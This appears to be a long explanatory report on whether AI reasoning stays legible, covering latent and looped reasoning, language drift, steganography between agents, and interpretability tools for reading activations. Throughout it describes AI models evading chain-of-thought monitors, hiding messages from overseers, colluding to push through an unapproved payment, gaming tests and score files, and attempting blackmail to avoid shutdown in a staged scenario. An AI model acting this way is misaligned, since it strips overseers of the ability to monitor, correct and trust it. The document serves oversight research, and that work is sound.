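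OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 thus came mostly from training done after the base model and from reasoning models, which get their results by writing more. Readable reasoning may have owed a good deal to this period, now over, when base models were hardly improving.

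The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the series is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Models that divide text into tokens differently are also hard to compare.

Pachocki has proposed perplexity as a shared measure for developers to use in setting common safety standards. If they ever agreed on a limit, it would probably also slow the growth of what models can do without a written chain of thought (no-CoT capability). draganover asks every leading developer to publish how its models' no-CoT time horizons vary with perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

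### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

An ordinary model's last layer produces a vector, h, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The software uses h only to pick a token, and the next run starts from the vector for that token. The first layer never receives anything else that h contained. Hao and colleagues removed this restriction in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), whose method is known as Coconut. While the model is reasoning, it skips the choice of a token and uses h itself as the input to the next run:

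ordinary model: next input = vector for the token picked from h

Coconut: next input = h

After a fixed number of these steps, the model goes back to producing tokens to write its answer. The researchers started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trained it on written reasoning. They then replaced the written steps, a few at a time, with vectors.

On logic puzzles that required a search through many connected facts, Coconut got 97% right, compared with about 78% for the same model with written reasoning. It did worse on school mathematics, where it got 34% and the model with written reasoning got 43%. Coconut may have done better on the puzzles because a vector can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a token commits the model to one.

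The toy model that does three arithmetic steps per run had to write "32, 50, 11" to finish its nine-step calculation. If it were rebuilt this way, it would write only "11".

### Running the same layers again

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a different approach. Its model has only eight distinct layers: two at the start, four in the middle and two at the end. Before writing each token, the model runs the middle four repeatedly, feeding their output back into them, a design called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. With 32 repeats, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. More repeats improved the model's results on reasoning tests, up to a point, without it writing any more text.

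A looped model still has to pick a token at the end of each run and start the next run from it. If a layers run once and b layers run r times, the longest chain of dependent steps with t tokens before the answer is

(t + 1) × (a + r × b)

Looping therefore raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If the toy model ran its layers three times, it could do nine steps per run, enough to finish the nine-step calculation without writing any working. For a 90-step calculation, it would still have to write at least nine intermediate results, compared with 29 without loops. A Coconut version could do all 90 steps and write only the answer.

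Most of the recent work aimed at practical models uses loops. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, first published in late 2025, Zhu and colleagues report that looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on a range of tests. These are strong results for small models, but leading systems are far larger. Research on loops as a replacement for written reasoning continued in 2026, in papers such as *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* and *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*.

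### What is known about Astra's design

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer. According to the post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report compared the design to the one from Geiping and colleagues.

Fortune (2026) wrote that part of Astra's reasoning would therefore not appear in natural language. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka objects that repeating layers doesn't by itself suppress a chain of thought. It adds computation before each token, just as extra layers would, so the model may need to write fewer intermediate steps. Moving from a small model to a larger one, such as from GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol, has the same effect, he says. He also acknowledges that the report may have misunderstood the technique.

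Raschka is right about the mechanism, but loops are easier to add than layers. The model from Geiping and colleagues can run more loops after training if a setting is changed, whereas a larger model has to be trained. A developer could therefore make a looped model's reasoning less visible without introducing a new model that outsiders could notice.

Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said The Information had caused undue alarm. According to Fortune, they explained that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design for the sake of the model's reasoning. This implies that Astra has some loops, but outsiders would need to know how many to judge how strict the limit is.

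It is also unclear how much the loops contributed to Astra's half-hour horizon, since a better base model would have raised it too. Korbak ruled out "architecture changes" as the cause of Astra's lower monitorability, and Gizmodo takes him to mean recurrent depth. He also co-wrote the November study, which finds that some architectural changes do improve no-CoT reasoning. Both claims could be true if OpenAI used loops sparingly in Astra.

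Astra still reasons in words. AISI read its raw chain of thought and could generally understand it, although the style was compressed and more phrases were unclear than in earlier models. No leading system is publicly known to reason at length as Coconut does, by passing vectors from one step to the next.

### How much a vector can carry

Discussions of latent reasoning often compare the capacity of a token with that of a vector. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

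log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

A vector of 8,000 sixteen-bit numbers can hold

8,000 × 16 = 128,000 bits

which is about 7,700 times as much. Writing looks like a terrible way for a model to pass on its work.

Both numbers are upper limits, and in practice both channels carry far less. Some tokens are much more likely than others, so an average token carries less than 16.6 bits. At a perplexity of 4, it carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

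The vector a model computes from a text can't contain more information than the text. A prompt of 1,000 tokens carries at most 16,600 bits, so a vector computed from that prompt alone can't carry more, however many numbers it has. A difference between two vectors is also useless unless later layers respond to it, and changing the last digit of one number usually doesn't affect what the model does next.

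Capacity is also a poor guide to usefulness. The toy model had to pass on the number 32, which one token does perfectly. A vector helps when the intermediate result is hard to put into a word, such as a list of five possible moves and how promising each looks.

The comparison also makes ordinary models seem more restricted than they are. Each layer can use a mechanism called attention to look up vectors that the model computed at the same depth for earlier tokens. The narrowness of the channel also doesn't explain why text is readable, since a vector with only 17 bits of content would still be unreadable without a key.

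### Reasons to switch and reasons to wait

Looped models could reduce the computation a task requires. If a looped model does 60% more computation per token but writes half as many tokens, it needs only 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 times the computation for the same task, and users may get their answers sooner. Loops also save memory because the repeated layers share their weights, which is useful on a phone or a crowded server. And if Coconut's advantage on search problems carried over to large models, a developer might switch for the better performance alone.

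Training is harder, at least for models that pass vectors from run to run. When a model trains on written reasoning, the software already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once. Each vector comes from the previous run, so the software has to do the runs in order. A model that uses six vectors, for example, needs six runs before it can start on its answer.

Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because it needs varied attempts and a probability for the reasoning in each. Choosing tokens at random provides both. A vector fed straight back into the model is the same every time and has no such probability, so researchers have to add randomness some other way. Looped models avoid this problem because they still choose tokens, which may be why loops seem to have reached a leading model first.

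Developers would also lose a tool for finding their own mistakes. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many did. Transcripts showed that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a software setting whose name contained "single_true". This flaw and others led OpenAI to retire the test. If the model had reasoned in vectors, the engineers would have seen only its answers and tool calls.

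Safety norms are a weaker obstacle. In a talk on *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak called a move to architectures that reason in vectors "probably most worrying" among the threats to readable reasoning. He and his colleagues suggested that developers who release such a model should explain the decision in its system card. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that development choices could easily destroy the ability to monitor reasoning. The warning comes from the companies that make those choices, since the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body. The brief recommends publishing tests of monitorability, but nothing obliges a developer to keep a model's reasoning readable.

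The norm seems to have some influence, since OpenAI's researchers responded to the report about Astra by stressing how little they had used loops. But it is hard to turn into a rule. If loops were banned, developers could still add ordinary layers, and if total depth were limited, a better base model could still do more with the same layers. A limit on the no-CoT time horizon would cover all three, if somebody could measure it using uncontaminated problems and prevent models from deliberately doing badly.

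Small amounts of looping seem likely to spread because they save money and reduce readable text only gradually. A full switch from text to vectors would have to improve ability more to justify the difficulty of training.

### What would still be legible after a switch

If a developer switched fully, its logs would still contain every input, tool call and final answer. An investigator looking into the payment script would have the same six entries and could still rerun the agent with changes. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR would have had the message board and the agents' commands, but not the private reasoning that showed many of the agents were interested in the scorer.

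Losing written reasoning would make AI systems much harder to monitor, since monitors in OpenAI's 2025 tests did much worse when they saw only actions and outputs. Actions may already matter more for monitoring the newest models. Zvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, although monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

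Activations would also remain, and Pachocki and colleagues name them alongside actions as another way to monitor a model. They would be harder to recover after the event. With an ordinary model, an investigator can recompute activations from the log because each recorded token corrects the replay. Vectors that never become tokens don't provide this correction, so a small rounding difference in one step carries over into the next and may grow.

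The operator could store the vectors instead. Each would take up 16,000 bytes, compared with about four for a token. If each of the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced on the Navier–Stokes problem had been a vector, the record would fill about 2,080 terabytes rather than 520 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte, storing it would cost about $42,000 a month, which a large developer could easily afford. But nobody could read the record as text, and a monitor would need special tools to extract any information from it.

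Korbak and colleagues suggest studying hybrid designs that keep part of the reasoning visible. For example, a model might write one sentence after every ten vectors. A monitor could then follow the outline of a plan, but the reason for the extra zero might be in the vectors between sentences.

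## Messages whose meaning is hidden

Even when a log records every message AI agents send one another, a monitor may not be able to tell what the messages mean. Suppose the agent editing the payment script deliberately raised the limit so that a supplier's €60,000 invoice would be paid without approval. It then asks a second agent, which is reviewing the code, to let the change through. The request could take four forms.

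| Form | What the log holds | Why a monitor could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | "I raised the limit so the invoice clears. Please approve." | Nobody reads it |
| Shorthand | "LIM_UP INV60 CLR REV_OK" | The reader doesn't know the abbreviations |
| Innocent text with a second meaning | "All amounts are now in cents. Tests pass." | It looks like an ordinary report |
| Vectors | Several million numbers | There are no words to read |

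Almost any monitor that read the plain request would catch it. The difficulty is volume, as with the agents' message board of July 2026, and false alarms make it worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, from February 2026, describes a monitor that looks for customers using the model to hack. On deliberately hard test examples, only 24.1% of its flags on the model's responses were correct. The card warns of a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem that can delay finding real attackers.

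### How models' wording drifts

Shorthand doesn't have to be a deliberate disguise. A model's wording can move away from ordinary language during training, which researchers call language drift.

A change in meaning is hardest to spot when the words are ordinary. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post from OpenAI, describes part of the o3 model's training, before any safety training. As training went on, the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" appeared more often in the model's reasoning and increasingly referred to whatever might be checking or grading the model. Researchers needed extensive manual review to notice the change. A program that searched transcripts for "grader" would have missed a sentence that used "scoreboard" instead.

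Other drift is easier to see. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, so a monitor that reads several languages would miss little. Translation helps less with o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which a commenter quotes under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post about the causes of drift.

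Some of this text may be useful to the model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning made the models perform considerably worse. But not all of it can help much. Another commenter on the LessWrong post describes a transcript that repeats the same 14-word phrase 14 times.

Sullivan and Koller trace drift to reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. Any reasoning that leads to the right answer earns the same reward, so nothing keeps the wording close to human language. If a model instead learns to imitate worked solutions, training penalises it for departing from them. They prove that drift has a limit under imitation but none under the answer-only reward. The proof shows how much drift the reward permits, which may be far more than usually happens.

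Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school maths problems, both by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Other small models then tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For the Llama and Gemma models, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. For the Qwen model there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had given an answer. They conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover a new way of solving a problem.

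That fits the results, but the evidence is thin because it compares one model with two others on a single set of problems. The imitating models had also been trained on solutions written for people to read, so it isn't surprising that other readers could follow their output.

The paper's most pessimistic claim is that limiting drift must limit performance. The proof is less worrying than it sounds, because the paper measures drift in the answers as well as the reasoning. A model that wrote perfect English and was certain of every correct answer would count as having drifted without limit, since people make mistakes. Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested the claim by experiment, but they cite a real example of the trade-off. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and penalising this made its text more readable but its performance slightly worse.

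Commenters on LessWrong disagree about whether drift in meaning is normal. One thinks it is the default when a developer rewards only results, and that the endless repetition in the finished o3 came from its later safety training. Another replies that o3 is an outlier, because many other companies' models, including some more capable than o3, reason in something close to ordinary English. The first answers that those companies may have trained the reasoning to look that way. Outsiders can't check, because developers seldom publish whether or how they train their models' reasoning.

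*If Anyone Builds It* predicts that smarter AIs will write notes that people can't decode, just as scientists in the year 1100 couldn't have decoded Einstein's. The ideas would be as much of an obstacle as the wording.

### The prisoners' problem

Unlike strange wording, steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent one, gives a monitor no warning that it is missing something. Encryption does give a warning, because it hides only a message's content. A prison warden who sees scrambled text knows that the prisoners have a secret.

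The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons set out the problem in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will carry their letters, but only if he can read everything in them. He also hopes to fool them with forged letters, so they insist on adding a code to each letter they write to prove it is genuine.

The prisoners can hide a message in that code. Simmons summarises his earlier result in a later paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If the proof of authenticity takes up r bits, the prisoners can use l of them for a secret message and keep r − l as protection against forgery, without changing the visible letter. With r = 20 and l = 5, a forger's chance of guessing a valid code rises from about one in a million to one in 33,000, but the prisoners can secretly choose among 32 prearranged escape plans.

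Simmons showed that such a channel could exist. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave a way to measure how well it is hidden. The warden sees a message and has to decide whether the sender is innocent. Let P_C(q) be the probability that an innocent sender writes message q, and P_S(q) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. The measure is the relative entropy between the two:

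D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(q) log₂ [ P_C(q) / P_S(q) ]

For each possible message, the formula divides the probability that an innocent sender would write it by the probability that a guilty sender would. It then averages the logarithms of these ratios over the messages an innocent sender might write. If every message is equally likely from both senders, each ratio is 1, so the average logarithm is 0. The warden then learns nothing by reading, and Cachin calls the system perfectly secure. A higher average means the messages give the warden more evidence. If the average is 0.1 and he never accuses an innocent prisoner, he will miss at least 93% of hidden messages (2^−0.1 ≈ 0.93).

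A small difference becomes visible over many messages. Suppose an innocent agent writes "Tests pass" in half its reports and "All tests pass" in the rest, while an agent with something to hide uses the shorter version 60% of the time. D is then about 0.03, and the warden can learn almost nothing from a single report. Over a thousand independent reports, he would expect about 500 short versions from the innocent agent and 600 from the other, a gap much too large to be chance. The large number of transcripts makes monitoring expensive, but it would help him here.

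Sullivan and Koller define drift with the same formula, using human language as the innocent distribution. When drift is heavy, the value is high and anyone can see that the text is odd. A message stays hidden only if the value is close to zero.

All of this assumes the warden knows what innocent messages look like. Cachin warns that his model's validity depends on how accurately it describes real data. If innocent prisoners sent each other random digits, an encrypted letter would be perfectly hidden, but no warden would allow such letters.

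An AI developer has an advantage over the warden because it can compute the exact probability its model gives to any text. But if every copy of the model hides messages, those probabilities reflect the hiding, and the developer has no text known to be free of hidden messages for comparison. An older model might provide some, though its text would also differ from the newer model's for many harmless reasons.

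### What two AI systems would need

Two AI systems can hide a second message in a text only if the text has room for it. If the wording carries two bits per token on average, a 500-token report can hide at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters at eight bits each, which is enough for a sentence or two. A reply limited to "approve" or "reject" can carry at most one bit.

They would also need a reason to hide meaning. The invoice gives them one in the made-up case, but normal work usually doesn't. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes pressures both for and against hidden meanings. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from how it wrote before reinforcement learning. This discourages visible drift but might not prevent familiar words from taking on new meanings, so it could make steganography more likely. But a model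 also has to write final answers that people understand, and maintaining a second system of meaning alongside ordinary language is inefficient.

The last requirement is a shared convention. The prisoners had to agree on their 32 plans before the guards separated them, and in Cachin's model the two parties have already exchanged a secret key. Copies of one AI model may not need to agree in advance. They share the same weights, so if one copy would interpret a phrase in an unusual way, the others probably would too. The agents on the July message board often seemed to understand one another's shorthand without explanation.

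An experiment on training suggests that related models can also pick up patterns that people don't see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues had a "teacher" model that liked owls write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, but only if both had started from the same base model. Nature Asia, reporting the version published in *Nature* in 2026, notes that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits tested were simple. The title of another 2026 paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. In any case, the student had to be trained, whereas agents that read each other's messages at work keep the same weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about them.

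Closely related models can also diverge. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, Llama models began with identical weights and trained on the same problems, but separate runs of reinforcement learning changed them in different ways. They were worse at following one another's reasoning than models trained by imitation. Companies use their own older models as monitors, and an older model might not share a newer one's conventions, though an exact copy would.

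Unlike a secret between two people, a convention that comes only from the copies' weights is available to anyone who has those weights. The developer can give another copy the same message in the same context and study how it reacts, although the copy may not answer questions honestly. If the agents instead agreed on a code while they worked, their logs should contain the discussion.

Experiments on whether models can hide messages have given mixed results. The 2025 roadmap says that nobody had yet shown models doing this to a significant degree without specific instructions or training. *NEST* (2026) tested leading models that were told to hide their reasoning inside innocent text. They could hide a result, but none could reason and hide the reasoning at the same time on any of five kinds of task. The paper concludes that developers don't yet need to monitor for such hidden reasoning, though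 each generation of models is better at encoding a signal. *Despite Instructions* (September 2026) reports that leading agents improvise covert channels against their instructions, so the 2025 statement may already be out of date.

### Sending vectors in place of text

Latent reasoning doesn't appear in a model's transcript because it is done in vectors of numbers, and agents can send such vectors to one another. As a model reads, the software stores vectors for each token in a KV cache for use in later steps. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) describes LatentMAS, a system in which an agent does some of its reasoning in vectors and then sends its whole cache as the message. If the receiver is the same model, it puts this cache in front of its own and continues from there.

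The paper gives the example of finding the highest point in each of the five largest US states. Three agents read two Wikipedia articles each and report to a fourth, which gives the answer. The log contains entries such as "Alaska 20,310" if they report in words, but blocks of numbers if they send caches. The caches also carry much that the receiver doesn't need, so even an investigator who could decode one might not know which part mattered.

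Copies of the same model again have an advantage because they can share caches directly, whereas different models generally need a translation step, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. Developers have a reason to use cache sharing, since *KVMARK* (2026) cites consistent gains in accuracy over text on mathematics, common-sense and coding tests, with no extra training. However, *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) reports that the multi-agent systems companies deploy still communicate only in natural language.

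Although a cache is unreadable, it isn't disguised, and agents can share caches only if whoever builds the system chooses to connect them that way. An investigator could also give a stored cache to another copy of the model and ask it to put the contents into words. She would then have to judge whether that account was complete and honest, as she would with any chain of thought.

### Codes between people

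People have long used codes to hide meaning from anyone who reads their letters. American postal censors in the Second World War sometimes reworded telegrams in case the exact phrasing carried a signal. When one of them changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the original word was a code.

Those correspondents needed a code because somebody was reading their telegrams, whereas two employees can talk in a car park. An investigator who works out AI agents' convention a year later can still read their old messages if the operator kept them, but she can't recover what the employees said.

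## Reading a model's activations

A code can hide the meaning of an agent's messages, but the network still has to compute the words before it writes them. If the agent in the payment example raised the limit because of an unpaid invoice, that invoice probably affected its activations when it typed the extra zero. The developer can store those numbers or recompute them, but it is hard to find out what they mean.

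### The dispute over white boxes

In the 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose described AI systems as white boxes and human brains as black boxes. A developer can read every weight and activation in a network and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, accepted that developers have this access but denied that it amounts to understanding.

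Byrnes thought it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt and not "banana". Aircraft designers can work out far sooner why a plane tends to pitch left in thin air. Kaj Sotala, commenting under the post, expected researchers to have good tools for such questions about networks in less than a decade.

Pope and Belrose were mostly talking about how networks can be changed. Training software calculates how each weight affects the result and adjusts the weight accordingly, and this works even if nobody understands the network. They are right that no parent or employer has anything like it. But a developer can train a fault away without learning what caused it, so Byrnes has the better argument on legibility. He wanted both sides to drop the terms "white box" and "black box", since they could agree on the facts without them.

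### Karnofsky's four grades

Karnofsky's hope for "digital neuroscience" came with a description of what success would look like. The Cold Takes post lists four possible outcomes:

- Failure: networks stay about as hard to read as human brains, and nobody can build a lie detector for them.
- Basic mind-reading: researchers can tell whether an AI is deceiving them or pursuing a goal they didn't intend, though they may not be able to fix it.
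- Advanced mind-reading: researchers understand in detail why an AI behaves as it does and where any bad aim came from, and can make small adjustments until they have verified that it is gone.
- Mind-writing: researchers can alter the network directly, without relying on trial and error.

He expected researchers to reach at least basic mind-reading if they had several decades before AI transformed the world. If they had less than ten years, he put the chance at about 50%.

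### Probes

The simplest way to look for something in activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property. A developer who wanted a probe for deception would:

1. collect texts in which the model deceives somebody and similar texts in which it is honest
2. record the activations at one layer for each text
3. find a direction that separates the two groups
4. measure how far new activations lie in that direction, and flag those beyond a threshold.

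A common choice of direction is the difference between the two averages:

w = (average for deceptive texts) − (average for honest texts)

score = w · h

Here h is the new activation vector. Suppose each vector has only two numbers. If the activations average (3, 2) on the deceptive texts and (1, 2) on the honest ones, then w is (2, 0). The averages score 6 and 2, so the developer might set the threshold at 4. A new activation of (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, so the probe flags it.

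Probes take little compute to run, but each one detects only what its developer thought to look for. A deception probe also needs examples of deception, and there are few confirmed cases of a model deceiving people for reasons of its own. Even the Hugging Face attackers apparently weren't hiding from OpenAI's staff. Developers can instruct a model to lie, but a probe trained on those lies may learn to detect the instruction, or play-acting, and miss a lie that nobody asked for.

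A probe can also detect information that the network holds but doesn't use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, describes an experiment on this with 90 questions that a model can answer only by first working out an unstated idea. For example, the unstated idea in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs" is "spider". The researchers built a probe for each idea by averaging the activations from several prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all the ideas.

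They then divided each probe into a word-related part and a remainder. The word-related part was a combination of directions that make the model more likely to say particular words, and it typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance. When they replaced this part with that of a different idea, the model's answer changed to match in 61% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when they also prevented the change from affecting the word-related directions.

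So most of what these probes measured had little influence on the answer. A probe that read "the invoice is unpaid" from an agent's activations would show that the network represented that fact, but the fact might have had nothing to do with the extra zero.

### Features

Probes require a developer to choose a property in advance. Feature methods try to list whatever a network represents by breaking each activation vector into simpler pieces:

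h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. A list of features can be much longer than the vector itself, so there are many ways to write the same vector. The usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, learns its features from a large number of activations and looks for the description that uses the fewest at a time. It does this by minimising

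‖h − Σ aₖdₖ‖² + λ Σ |aₖ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance.

For example, suppose the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (4, 3). The activation equals four times the first feature plus three times the second, but it also equals five times the third. The method would choose the second description, which is simpler because it uses only one feature.

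The result is a list of numbered directions with no names. A person or a model then has to look at the texts that activate each feature most and guess what they have in common. Researchers can also trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, Anthropic's earlier study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced unwritten reasoning and rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

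The 2026 paper also tested which features the rest of the network responds to. The researchers ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they matched directions for particular words, then took 2,000 from each of six bands. They measured how strongly the next layer amplified each feature, compared with a random direction. It amplified the most word-like features most, and those in the bottom half of the ranking little more than random directions. In the middle of the network, layers amplified the word directions themselves about ten times as much as random directions.

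In some of the earlier layers, though, the network amplified the most word-like features even more than it amplified the word directions. The researchers take this as a sign that some features capture ideas no single word does. A feature list may therefore catch things a list of words would miss, but training the autoencoder that produces it is expensive, and the list won't include any idea the autoencoder didn't learn.

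### Putting activations into words

The method at the centre of the 2026 paper produces words directly. It is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of derivatives, and it asks what an activation would tend to make the model say, now or later. The researchers build it as follows:

1. They run the model on 1,000 ordinary texts.
2. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations would change the last layer's output, at the same token and at later ones.
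3. They average these effects over all the texts, which gives one table, J, for each layer.
4. To read a new activation, they multiply it by J and convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

In symbols, with W as the model's usual table for turning its last vector into token scores,

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The highest-scoring tokens are the method's reading of the activations. Averaging over many texts matters because in any one text, a change might favour the word "spider" for reasons peculiar to it. Training software computes the same kind of derivatives, so the access Pope and Belrose emphasised also helps with Byrnes's problem.

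When a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether the model was using this concept, the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

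The lens can also recover steps that a model doesn't need to write. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 straight away, so a transcript would contain only the answer. In the model's layers, however, 21 reached the top of the lens's readings first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

Other methods describe an activation in whole sentences. In a natural-language autoencoder, for example, one part turns the activation into a text description and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Sentences can express relationships that a list of words can't, but these methods take considerably more compute and may produce a fluent description that doesn't match anything in the network.

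### Models with planted goals

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the lens could reveal a bad motive by using it on models they knew had one. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and later safety training had only partly corrected it. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a program to check credit card numbers. Half of the requests didn't mention tests. They made the model begin each reply with "I", and the readings at that word contained terms such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". An unaltered model's readings contained almost no such terms.

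The words were already there at an earlier stage of training, when the model had read documents about cheating but hadn't yet been rewarded for it. So they may partly reflect what it had read rather than an intention to cheat. The lens showed no sign of the problem on requests that didn't involve code, so a check based on ordinary conversation would have missed it.

Another model had learned to exploit an automatic grader's biases and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" were among its top 25 words even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared in a comparison model. However, the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know this would have seen them in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "prompt", and might have passed over them.

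### Taking away the suspicion of a test

An investigator learns less from rerunning an agent if the agent suspects a test. Anthropic's researchers used the lens to address this problem in a well-known staged scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the readings included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

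The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and about two dozen related tokens. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

| | Unaltered model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the situation was a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Monitoring the chain of thought would have caught most of the suspicion, because the model usually wrote it down, but monitoring couldn't have shown what the model would do without the suspicion. The altered model still refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, generally because it judged blackmail to be wrong, so the suspicion explains only part of the good behaviour.

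Removing those directions probably affects more than the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The altered model can't easily represent fakery, so it may reason badly about other things in the emails, and no customer uses it. The 13 runs are a reason to distrust the original result of zero, but they don't show how often the unaltered model would blackmail somebody in a real office.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

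Anthropic has also applied the lens to scenarios from the audit it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. In one, described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "realistic" during the sentence in which the model decided to make the edit, perhaps because the false figures had to look plausible, and "manipulation" as it typed them.

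In another scenario, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's code, then decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word related to deception.

In both cases the log would have been enough to catch the act, because the model had to edit a file. The readings add evidence about why the model did it, which the payment script's log lacked. If "trick" or "secretly" had appeared in the readings as the agent typed the extra zero, a miscount would be a less likely explanation.

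Such words can also have innocent causes. In another scenario from the audit, a tool gave a wrong result and the model silently replaced it with the right one. "Hiding" appeared in the readings before the tool had returned anything, which the researchers attribute to the model's instructions describing its tool calls as private. A model writing a detective story or fixing a security flaw would presumably produce many suspicious words too. The audit examples are individual cases, so they don't show how often the lens raises a false alarm, which a developer would need to know to use it on millions of transcripts.

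On Karnofsky's scale, these results reach basic mind-reading in some staged cases. Researchers could see signs of deception and planted goals, but not reliably. Advanced mind-reading is much further off, because it would require showing that a bad aim is absent. The swaps are a limited form of mind-writing, since replacing "spider" with "ant" changes one step of one calculation. Anthropic's researchers made the swaps without understanding the whole network, so progress needn't follow the order of Karnofsky's list.

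### What the lens misses

The paper gives one good reason to expect that serious plotting would be visible. Anthropic reports that researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its ability to reason through several steps fell to nearly zero. If planning a fraud takes that kind of reasoning, some of the plan should show up in the lens, much as a long calculation has to show up in a chain of thought.

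*Verbalizable Representations* warns that the lens could miss misconduct a model has practised enough, just as it missed a model's character count in another experiment. The model was continuing passages whose lines all broke at about the same width, so it had to keep track of how many characters each line held. No numbers appeared in the readings while it did this, but they appeared at once when the researchers asked how long the lines were. The model had the information throughout, but the lens showed it only when the model had to report it or reason with it.

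The opposite mistake is to assume that a word in the readings affects the model's answer when it doesn't. Researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and several tasks, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often for each. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The readings alone had not shown this difference between the tasks.

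The lens also covers only a small part of the network's activity, since the word directions active at any moment account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Some of its readings make no sense. It is particularly weak on numbers. Swapping one country for another usually worked, but swapping number words worked poorly, so the lens is less suited to investigating an error such as an extra zero.

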